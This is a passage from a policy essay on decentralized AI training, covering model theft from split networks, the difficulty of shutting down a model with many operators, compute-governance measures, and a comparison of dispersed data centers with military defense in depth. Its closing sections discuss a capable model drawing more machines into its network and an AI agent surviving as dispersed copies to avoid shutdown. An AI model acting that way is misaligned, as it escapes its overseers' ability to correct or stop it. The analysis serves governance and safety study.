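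The formula assumes that the thief has only a small share of the machines. If one party held a third of the 320 machines, assigned at random, it would have at least one copy of every stage more than half the time. A government that seized a third of them on the same night would have the same chance. The extra copies make this easier, but as Long wrote in 2024, a network whose members come and go needs them, because it would lose a stage when the last machine holding it left.

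So far, Pluralis has tested the method only on small models, in simulations on a single machine. Long and colleagues changed two language models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 times without noticeably affecting their predictions. When they joined layers of the larger model taken from different times, the result at first predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Training it to a moderate level of quality took at least 60 percent of the compute needed to reach that level from scratch.

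That is a serious obstacle, but it falls short of the company's earlier standard. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* required that extracting a usable model take more compute than training one from scratch. In the test, using stolen pieces saved up to 40 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch.

Long and colleagues also describe a faster attack, in which a thief who can observe the same input passing through the network at both times may be able to calculate the missing factor directly. They consider this impractical and easy to prevent, but their experiments don't cover a real network or attacks that exploit details such as timing. Pluralis ran all the tests itself, and its plan to share the model's revenue among participants would fail if anyone could copy the model and offer it more cheaply.

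The claim is also about participants and may not extend to the company that runs the network. Pluralis's own machines apparently did most of the computing for Pluralis-8B, so the company could very likely have assembled the model alone. An order to Pluralis might therefore have been enough to obtain it.

### Stopping a model with many operators

Some researchers want governments to be able to shut down an AI model that people are misusing or that doesn't do what its developers intended. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralized networks could make this impossible. When one company runs a model, a few people can switch it off. Publishing the parameters makes that harder, but running a large model for many users still takes specialized chips, most of them in big clusters that few can afford, and a government can intervene at those clusters. If a network of independent owners supplied the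 chips instead, there might be no obvious place to intervene and nobody to hold responsible.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* calls this the most significant long-term risk of such networks. The model keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold it. Participants who earn money from it have a reason to stay, and newcomers who want the same income may replace those who leave. Long also considers a model capable enough to influence people and draw more machines into the network. Kryś and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI systems that act on their own.

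Long writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time, which is probably too strict. In the example with 32 stages and ten copies of each, if a random half of the machines left at once, the network would have about a 97 percent chance of still having every stage. If 80 percent left, the chance would fall to about 3 percent. A government could therefore interrupt the model without reaching every participant, although the remaining owners might have saved the missing stages on disk.

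Outsiders could also spoil a training run by joining it and contributing bad updates. Long suggests this as an emergency measure, but it would fail if the network became good at checking contributions. It wouldn't stop people from using an already trained model.

He nevertheless expects these networks to reduce the overall risk from AI. Their training methods and data would be public, and one person couldn't change the model for a harmful purpose unless many others agreed. But that requirement also makes it hard to stop a model that most participants want to keep. Long and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the parameters would also prevent outsiders from inspecting or disabling them, and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They propose that participants monitor the model together and publish records of its behavior, which would leave much of the supervision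 to people who profit from the model.

For now, distributed training networks depend on some central coordination, which a government could target. An order to Cloudflare, for example, could have interrupted the Covenant-72B run, but participants could have restarted the network, as they did after its main developer left.

Money is another limit. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the leading startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, or 0.4 percent of the estimated cost of Colossus 2. Networks that pay their participants would presumably lose many of them if the payments stopped or lost their value.

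Methods that reduce communication let the chips be farther apart, but a training run still needs just as many. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to stay useful, and suggest extending them to fast memory and to the equipment that connects chips within a machine.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Kryś and colleagues, one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. This requires storing each parameter in no more than about 6 bits. Once the parameters of such a model are public, shutting down the network that trained it won't remove it from private computers. But one desktop can serve only a few users at a time, so serving millions still requires many chips and the electricity to run them.

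## Finding and regulating dispersed compute

Since anyone can copy a finished model onto another computer, many researchers would rather have governments regulate training, while the developer still needs a lot of hardware. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that also go into a model:

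- It is *detectable*. Large training runs need thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and whose owners have to apply for permits and electricity. In 2023 only about 140 data centers in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts.
- It is *excludable*. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. That doesn't work for a published algorithm, because everyone who has read the paper can keep a copy.
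- It is *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. There is no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.
- Its *supply chain is concentrated*. As of 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs.

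Dispersal affects the four properties differently:

| Property | One campus | Several large linked sites | Many small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes, from satellite images, permits and power use | Yes, in the same ways | Often only from sales records, informants or inspections |
| Excludable | The owner can cut off any user | The same | The same with one owner; with many, each controls only its own chips |
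| Quantifiable | Count the chips | Add up the sites | Only if someone knows which sites belong to the same run |
| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes for new chips, less so for those already sold |

Dispersing compute reduces detectability most. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) judge that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. The smallest site in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design would hold about 270,000 H100-equivalents, so spreading a frontier run over 23 sites would not hide it.

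Transformer, drawing on Heim and Pilz, adds that governments could track the big companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up, and could see the construction of fiber between sites. Fiber construction will be a weaker clue if developers adopt methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, which can often use existing connections.

Even on a single campus, an observer can't tell what the chips are doing by looking at the building. Sastry and colleagues point out that the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns. They also note that most data centers do work other than AI.

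Today's decentralized networks are easy to find because they advertise for participants. Even a regulator could have joined the Covenant-72B run. The difficulty for a regulator is deciding who should receive an order. Detection is a problem mainly when one party secretly spreads its own chips over many small sites.

### What the law counts

A law can apply to a training run that nobody has noticed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), another MIRI paper, summarizes the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report incidents, meet transparency rules and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to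 $1 million.

Both laws count the total compute used to train a model, so a company that splits a run among 23 sites, or 2,300, has the same duties as one that trains the same model on a single campus. Splitting the run only gives the regulator fewer ways to notice a breach.

No open network has come close to either threshold. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest such runs keep growing fivefold a year, one will reach the EU threshold in early 2028. European officials may then have to decide who counts as the developer when one group wrote the software and many others supplied the chips.

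Rules about computing clusters are more exposed to dispersal. President Biden's executive order on AI, in the Federal Register (2023), told companies to report where their large clusters were and how much computing power each had. Until the Secretary of Commerce chose a better definition, a cluster was a set of machines that

- stood together in a single data center,
- had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and
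- could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

Meeting the last condition takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. Since all three conditions had to hold, a company with three linked sites of 40,000 H100s each would have had no cluster to report. It would still have had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Under the order, American cloud companies were to tell the government when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim definition covered a model only if it both needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster in a single data center. Read literally, this excluded any run split between two data centers, however large.

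President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. A later White House order required officials to review everything the government had done under it.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a much broader definition. It covers any group of AI chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same group if they are in one place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. The last condition covers a distributed run at any distance and link speed, so there is no obvious legal gap. But someone still has to show that two distant groups of chips are working together.

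The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would have needed that approval, and the Swiss Apertus model would have been illegal.

The limit of 16 H100s is meant to back up these thresholds. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. An illegal run on one unmonitored group would therefore be impractically slow, but the limit fails if groups combine their chips.

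Rahman finds that a developer could cross every one of these thresholds using only sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, though this would cost more than using a single site. The efficiency estimates behind that finding come from experiments with at most 16 replicas, but some of the simulated runs have up to 250 times as many.

### Registries, rewards and inspections

The most promising responses involve tracking chips, money and people. Rahman rates four of them for their likely effect on private groups and on states. These ratings are informed judgments, because no government has tried the measures against hidden training runs.

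| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | A registry needs only a law; location checks need new chips or suitable firmware |
| Memory limit for unregistered groups of chips | Medium | Medium | Needs no new hardware, but exists only in MIRI's draft |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | In use for violations of US securities law |
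| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | In use for arms control |

Rahman doesn't recommend capping internet speeds, which would burden everyone, or monitoring internet traffic, which would achieve very little.

#### Chip registries

A registry records who owns each chip and what happens to it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, every country would have 120 days to list its larger groups of chips, including their location, type, number, network links and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, to stop owners from reporting chips as scrap and keeping them.

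A dispersed run is less efficient than a central one, so it needs more chips for the same result, and more of them could be found missing from a registry. But the registry has to be nearly complete. If it missed 1 percent of the roughly 37 million H100-equivalents now running, the missing chips could together perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, at the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for large campuses. That is 20 times California's threshold. In practice, those chips would have many unrelated owners, and one party would have to gather a good share of them unnoticed.

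Future chips could help keep the list accurate. In *location verification*, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. If the answer arrives within 4 milliseconds, for example, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away, because a signal can't make a longer round trip in that time. With *offline licensing*, a chip stops working unless its owner regularly renews a license.

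Chips now in use don't have these features, and Rahman writes that engineers can't add them unless the chips already have certain firmware. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, expect that developing versions a state couldn't secretly defeat would take two to five years. Producing chips that contain them might then take another four years. They think upgrading existing chips could take only one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

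Today's chips will matter for a long time because the legal thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, and the chips that still work will perform as many operations as they do now. This will be true even if the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, which would reduce today's chips to about 6 percent of it in three years.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose requiring concentration by treaty rather than waiting for better chips. Every group of chips above the limit would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can reach, and no country could use so many buildings that monitoring them becomes impractical. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a bigger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

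This duty conflicts with dispersing compute to protect it from attack, which the UAE is considering. The draft's commentary describes the ease of disabling concentrated chips as an advantage because it helps deter governments from breaking the treaty.

#### Memory limits

Because each DiLoCo replica holds a complete model, the memory at a site limits the size of the model it can train. The ratio of memory to speed varies widely among chips, so a site under a limit on speed alone can still have enough memory to train a large model. Rahman proposed capping unregistered groups of chips at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and said that MIRI's draft treaty counted only speed. The current draft includes the memory cap.

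Rahman estimates that the cap lowers the largest model an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The lower figure is equivalent to 14 bytes per parameter, close to the 12 that Covenant-72B needed before counting its outer optimizer. To train a model of the same quality, a developer would need about five times as many sites, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. Ordinary research workstations and standard eight-GPU H100 servers would stay below the cap.

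Higher costs alone wouldn't stop a rich developer. The cap is useful mainly because every additional site needs equipment, premises and staff, so regulators have more to find with the other measures.

#### Whistleblowers

Dispersing a secret project across many sites makes it harder to hide. A small team can run a single facility, but hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and repair the machines. If each person has an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report in a year is 22 percent with 50 people and over 99 percent with 1,000. Colleagues influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller.

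Rewards could raise those chances. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. Rahman notes that the program has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which had passed the Senate by May 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. The act wouldn't cover unauthorized training, which would need a separate program.

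Rewards work much less well against governments, because an engineer in another country's secret program may have no safe way to collect the money and may believe in the project.

#### Inspections and financial records

A short-notice inspection, or *challenge inspection*, gives the owner little time to prepare. From 2011 to 2022, the United States and Russia had an agreement that allowed up to 18 such inspections of their nuclear forces a year.

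Eighteen visits would cover very few small data centers, but inspectors need to find only one that is taking part in an illegal training run. Suppose a country has 1,000 such sites and inspectors choose 18 at random. If 20 sites take part in the run, the inspectors have about a 31 percent chance of visiting at least one. If 200 take part, the chance is 98 percent. Tips and sales records would improve these odds by helping inspectors choose which sites to visit.

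Evidence from one site may lead inspectors to the others. But a training run that uses a method like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after inspectors close one site, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time. Regular large-scale monitoring also has a precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

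Financial investigators can help decide where to look. American law forbids people to split a large cash transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report, and banks watch for this. Investigators could watch for split chip purchases in the same way. This works best for the biggest training runs, which need hundreds of millions or billions of dollars' worth of hardware. A purchase of a few million dollars is not unusual for a company or university, and a state can more easily keep its spending out of the records.

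### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors who have located the chips still need to know what the chips are doing. One approach is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange, because the replicas in a training run need to communicate with one another, whereas copies of a finished model can serve users without doing so.

Training needs far more bandwidth than serving users. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The model's gradient takes up 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per number, so with an update every ten seconds, each replica has to exchange more than 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs that serves users handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 megabytes per second for the whole group, roughly 100,000 times less.

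They then tested the idea on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, in a project that MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised. A small program on each server measured the traffic between them:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of small language models | 2,000–3,000 MB/s |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating images | peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
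| Answering questions in text | about 0.01 MB/s |

An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second of traffic distinguished training from all other work, except for a brief spike whenever a server loaded a model. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alarm.

The same 1 megabyte per second could serve as a hard limit instead of an alarm. Sending DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would then take about 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the ordinary training run lasted only about an hour and a half.

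These results are encouraging, but the test used only four GPUs, far fewer than a commercial data center has. The text model ran on a single server, so it's no surprise that little data passed between the two. Companies often spread one large model over dozens of GPUs on several servers, and inspectors would have to draw the limit around the whole group, so training could continue inside it. In 100 days, one rack of 72 GPUs from Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft prohibits training. Limits of this kind would be more useful for enforcing the higher thresholds in the EU and California.

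Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, without the heavy compression that Covenant-72B's developers used, so they don't know whether the limit would stop the methods that send the least data. They see reinforcement learning as another possible gap, because it may produce little more traffic than serving users. If companies keep shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, this gap could become the more serious one.

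An engineer could install the software in a few weeks, and it reports how much data the chips exchange without revealing its contents. But it runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify the reports. The software may still be good enough for a company that wants to support a voluntary promise. A treaty between rivals would need tamper-resistant hardware, which other researchers have only begun to prototype.

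### Do thresholds still make sense?

In autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that compute thresholds would not last. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies as compute gets cheaper. If lawmakers raise it, they miss models that do more with less compute. As an example, Ball notes that models with only 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key tests 18 months later.

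He sees decentralized training as a third problem. Proposed rules would have made data centers check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a large model, but a developer could avoid the checks by dividing the work among several data centers.

That last objection holds for rules applied to individual facilities, but not for laws based on the total compute used in a training run. California's SB 53, passed a year after the essay, is one such law and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order. The objection about efficiency is stronger, and it applies wherever the chips are.

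Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms will weaken any threshold, so they set theirs low, would let the treaty's technical director change it immediately for up to 30 days, and would restrict research into more efficient training. Ball, by contrast, expects attempts at control to drive AI development out of sight, as happened in the war on drugs. He wants governments to put their effort into institutions that can deal with AI's effects.

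Transformer is less worried about dispersed training, calling it no policy nightmare "yet". It expects frontier models to need ever more chips, which makes their developers easier to track, and notes that cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of compute. But Kryś and colleagues think compute structuring, or splitting a run among several cloud companies, would be hard to detect unless the companies share information. In 2025 they found work on identity checks and monitoring too slow. Transformer also suggests an information-sharing program, so the disagreement is mostly about whether governments will set one up in time.

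Governments that rely on large data centers to enforce AI rules can control only models too big for a network of small participants to train. Epoch AI doubts that these networks will reach the frontier this decade, but expects better hardware and algorithms to keep them from falling very far behind. A rule that covers only the most capable models can therefore work for some years, but a rule meant to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands, such as help with designing a pathogen, will work only until a network can train a model that has it.

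Whether that would be a disaster depends partly on what else people can do about it. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and society can prepare defenses in the meantime. They also see benefits. Cheap models with many owners would make people and countries less dependent on a handful of companies. Hospitals, carmakers or individuals could contribute to training without handing over their private data, and countries could train a model together while keeping their data within their borders.

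Strict enforcement would give up much of this. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they consider the present course more dangerous. Under their definition, each Covenant-72B participant would have been over the limit on its own, since each had eight B200 GPUs, which are about as fast as 18 H100s. The machines in the Pluralis-8B run were mostly far smaller, but they worked together over a network and had a combined speed of about 40 H100s, so they would have counted as one cluster. The treaty would allow such a cluster only in a declared and monitored facility.

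## Whether dispersal works like defense in depth

Inspectors want chips gathered in a few known buildings, but an owner who fears attack might want to spread them out, much as large countries have survived invasion by using their space to wear the enemy down. By that analogy, distance itself would protect a training run, and ten sites spread over a continent should be much safer than ten around one city.

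### Giving up ground to gain time

In *defense in depth*, a defender holds a series of positions and gives up ground to slow and weaken an attacker. *Strategic depth* is the space between a country's borders and the places it must not lose, which makes this kind of defense possible.

The most famous case of defense in depth is the campaign of 1812, when the Russians retreated toward Moscow instead of fighting a decisive battle near the border. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who served in the Russian army that year, analyzed it in *On War*. By his count, Napoleon's main force had 250,000 men at Vitebsk, 182,000 at Smolensk and 130,000 at Borodino, where it was only about as strong as the Russian army. Napoleon took Moscow but could go no farther, and soon had to retreat.

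The invaders had to bring supplies along an ever longer road, through country that the retreating army had already emptied. They lost men to sickness and daily skirmishes, and had to leave others behind to guard the road, while the Russians were moving toward their own supplies and reinforcements. Clausewitz thought this kind of retreat needed a very large country, and that no other country in Europe was as large as Russia.

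He also insisted that the retreating army stay together, because an invader can attack the parts of a divided army one at a time with superior numbers. His version of the strategy relies on a large territory and an undivided army, whereas dispersing compute divides what the owner wants to protect.

The political analyst Edward Luttwak applied similar ideas to ancient Rome in a 1976 book. In his account, friendly states along the border at first gave Rome what The New York Review of Books calls "geographic depth" by absorbing small attacks and delaying large ones so the legions had time to arrive. Later, the legions held the frontier themselves. After the crises of the third century, Rome let invaders in, slowed them with forts and walled towns, and sent a mobile army to defeat them.

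*Redefining Roman Grand Strategy* (Kagan 2006) quotes Luttwak's judgment that holding the frontier was clearly better for the population but "impossibly costly to maintain". Defense in depth was therefore a second choice in Luttwak's account. According to Classics of Strategy, a website about strategic writing, the Romans he describes went back to holding the frontier whenever they could.

*Inherent Instability* (Stilgoe 2006), an undergraduate paper, lists what Luttwak's model requires. The forts have to hold out without help, the mobile army has to survive without the forts, and the invaders must be unable to continue until they have taken the forts. Stilgoe argues that the system failed against the Persian king Shapur II, who took two fortified cities before the Roman army arrived. Kagan reports that historians of Rome have rejected Luttwak's account more generally. Luttwak's model still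 explains how defense in depth is supposed to work, but Rome is poor evidence that it does.

Several other kinds of protection are easy to confuse with depth:

| Protection | What the defender does | What becomes harder for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Gives up ground and keeps fighting farther back | Staying strong while advancing |
| Dispersal | Divides the same compute among more sites | Hitting enough of it |
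| Redundancy | Keeps more compute than the work needs | Stopping the work by destroying part of it |
| Hardening | Adds walls, guards or air defense | Damaging or entering a site |
| Concealment | Hides the sites or their purpose | Finding targets |

An owner can have dispersal, redundancy or concealment without the other two. For example, a training run that needs all ten of its sites is dispersed but has no redundancy, and satellites can see all ten if they are large.

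### What distance does for a data center

Russia's size helped it against Napoleon because his army had to cross the country on foot. A missile doesn't have to pass through one data center to reach the next, so an attacker with five missiles can hit the five most distant of ten sites as easily as the five nearest, provided all are in range.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that an attacker could time its launches so that missiles reached American bomber bases on different continents almost simultaneously. He argued that spacing bases far enough apart that one bomb couldn't destroy two of them would force the enemy to use more weapons, but that putting an ocean between them added very little.

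A drone destroys a far smaller area than a nuclear bomb, so sites a few kilometers apart are already separate targets for drones. Longer distances help in other ways, such as putting the sites on different power grids or under different governments.

Distance from the attacker matters much more than distance between sites. Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against nearby bases as at intercontinental range, with more than twice the accuracy. A single campus far from any enemy has the same advantage as a group of remote sites.

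Crossing defended territory can also weaken a drone attack, because each additional air defense battery may shoot down some of the drones. This is the closest parallel to Clausewitz's retreat, although the batteries cause the losses rather than the distance. This protection has limits even in Russia, where Ukrainian drones disabled all or part of three Yandex data centers deep inside the country.

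Dispersal can make a model easier to steal, the opposite of what defense in depth is meant to do. In computer security, "defense in depth" means putting several layers of protection around one system. If an intruder has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through each of three layers, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1 percent. But if the owner keeps a full copy of the model at each of three sites, with one such layer around each, the intruder needs to get through only one layer to steal the model, and the chance of stealing at least one copy is 27 percent.

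#### Time to recover

Defense in depth also gains time, which the Russians used to bring up more troops. Dispersal gains time if the attacker can't strike every site at once and the training run continues at the surviving sites. Whether the extra time is enough depends on how quickly the owner can replace what it loses.

As an illustration, suppose a run at ten equal sites has 60 days of work left, or 600 site-days. The attacker permanently disables one site every ten days, and the others carry on without a pause. They complete 100 site-days in the first ten days, 90 in the next ten, and so on:

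10 × (10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1) = 550

The owner runs out of sites before the training run finishes. If the owner can replace every second site it loses, the run finishes after about 73 days.

That means adding a site every 20 days. Colossus 2, built unusually fast, took about eight months from clearing the land to its first working cluster. So the owner would need spare sites or rented chips, and would have to pay for that redundancy in addition to dispersal.

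The attacker in this example stays equally strong throughout. Real attackers run out of missiles, and dispersal can use up their stocks faster because there are more targets. That is a kind of attrition, but it depends on the number of sites and how cheaply the attacker can get more weapons.

#### Ground that the defender can afford to lose

Clausewitz wrote that an invader holds territory only on loan until the war is decided. The land is still there afterwards, even if the fighting has ruined the farms and towns, but destroyed chips are lost permanently. An attacker who captures a site may also get a complete copy of the model.

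He also thought the sacrifice was greatest when the defender had to give up weapons and supplies, or the places that made them. An owner whose power depends on compute makes that kind of sacrifice with every site it loses, and it has no empty territory to give up first.

Losing a site does the least harm when the others can do its work. Russia could keep fighting without Moscow, but a training run may depend on one location for its synchronizer, its only recent checkpoint or a part of the model that no other site holds. An owner can fix all of these weaknesses by keeping copies at other sites, but not by moving the sites farther apart.

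#### A reserve that can strike back

In both Clausewitz's and Luttwak's accounts, the defender retreats so that it can counterattack once the invader is weak and drive it out. A data center can't do this. Spare chips can take over the work of destroyed ones, but they don't remove the attacker, who can return to destroy the spares. A company depends on a government to strike back for it.

### The dispersal of nuclear bombers

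American planning for nuclear war in the 1950s is a closer model than Russia's retreat. Planners wanted enough bombers to survive a surprise attack that the country could still strike back. As Wohlstetter put it, a country deters an attack by being able to "strike second", which is different from having as many weapons as the enemy.

Wohlstetter thought many commentators were far too optimistic about bombers surviving an attack. Richard Rovere, for example, had written that only a madman would attack ten American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs, even with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were at ten different places, in shelters that would fail only if they were inside the crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving. With a thousand missiles aimed at each bomber, a missile would need only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying its target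 to produce those odds.

Dispersal was also expensive for the defender, because each new base cost much more than the one additional weapon the attacker needed to target it. A squadron of heavy bombers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and an enemy missile about $16 million. Wohlstetter calculated that the attacker could destroy at least ten dollars' worth of bombers for every dollar it spent, even allowing for missiles that failed or missed.

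The ratio can be even worse for data centers. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of power, a site with a tenth of its power would cost about $3.6 billion. If destroying it took a thousand drones at $50,000 each, the site would be worth 72 times the $50 million spent on the attack. If the owner needs the chips anyway, dispersal adds only the cost of separate buildings, power connections and staff, but even those cost far more than a few drones.

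Wohlstetter still considered some dispersal essential, but he wanted it combined with shelters, early warning and other measures, because no single one was enough. He saw particular advantages in missile submarines, which move and are hard to find. A large training site can't be moved or hidden like a submarine, since it needs hundreds of megawatts in one place.

He also accepted one argument for placing bases abroad, that attacking several countries is a more serious decision than attacking one. The same should hold for data centers. But he warned that a host country with a say over the weapons might not allow their use in a crisis. A company that trains its model in four countries likewise depends on four governments.

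#### Where the model fails

A bomber force and a training run differ most in what the survivors have to do. Surviving bombers need to receive one decision, and each can then carry out its mission in hours. But Wohlstetter counted communicating that decision among six hurdles a retaliatory force has to clear, and noted that an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy communication centers. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* adds that the people who make the decision also have to survive, along with a protected network for information to and from them.

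But an order to attack is a short message, while the sites in a training run have to exchange updates repeatedly for months. The attacker can use that time to find the cables, repair its weapons and try again. Newer training methods make these exchanges less frequent but still require them.

Bomber fleets and training clusters also differ in how much must survive an attack. A country might deter an attack with a small fraction of its bombers if those could still do terrible damage. A tenth of a training cluster can keep working, but it would take ten times as long to finish the same run, and by then a rival may have a better model.

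Dispersing chips discourages an attack only by making it less likely to achieve its purpose, while dispersing bombers also preserves the means to retaliate.

### Would a threatened owner disperse?

Realists, a school of thought in international relations, start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Applied to compute, their reasoning gives a short argument:

1. An actor that nobody else protects has to provide for its own security.
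2. Its power rests on compute.
3. Dispersal makes compute safer.
4. So it will disperse its compute.

The conclusion follows only if the actor also puts security ahead of speed and cost and has no better way to get security. The third premise is true only of some threats. Dispersal helps against missiles, but it can make theft easier and does little against a legal order to the company's head office.

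#### States

The first premise fits states best, but even they don't always respond to danger by spreading out. In the early 1950s the US Air Force recalled many bombers from overseas bases to the continental United States and used the foreign bases mainly for refueling. Wohlstetter writes that this drastically reduced the bombers' vulnerability. The Air Force gained security by moving them away from the enemy, to fewer parts of the world.

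Germany's dispersal of its wartime aircraft factories and the UAE's reported plans for Stargate fit the argument better, although both governments turned to dispersal only after attacks had begun. The UAE is also considering air defenses and underground sites. These cases suggest that states disperse when an attack has happened or seems close, and that they combine dispersal with whatever other defenses they can afford.

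Dispersal can make a state less secure if it alarms a rival. In 1954, RAND warned that a bomber force unable to survive a first strike would make both sides "trigger happy", since each would fear striking too late. Protecting the bombers would calm both sides, but protecting a data center could make a strike more likely under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff based on threats of sabotage. Bombers can deter a war without taking off, whereas an AI project makes its owner more powerful for as long as it runs, so a rival has a reason to strike before the protection is complete.

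#### Companies

The first premise is mostly false for companies in peacetime. Courts, police and an army protect them, and they worry more about competitors than missiles. SpaceXAI concentrated its compute in Memphis. OpenAI's compute is spread across its suppliers' buildings, but that isn't evidence that it feared attack. Companies that split their training between sites usually do so to get more electricity.

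Adding sites won't protect a company that fears its own government, because the government can give orders to the company's managers. Sharing the chips and the model among many independent owners might, but the company would then lose control of them, along with the power that the compute was supposed to provide.

#### Artificial agents

There is much less published work on AI systems that might want to protect their own compute. Kryś and colleagues discuss how decentralized networks could make such systems hard to shut down, as does Long, but running on such a network wouldn't make a system want to survive.

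If an agent did have such a wish, it would have little need to disperse a training run, because it could survive as copies of a finished model on a few computers in different places. But it would need the same chips and electricity as any company to become more capable through large-scale training.
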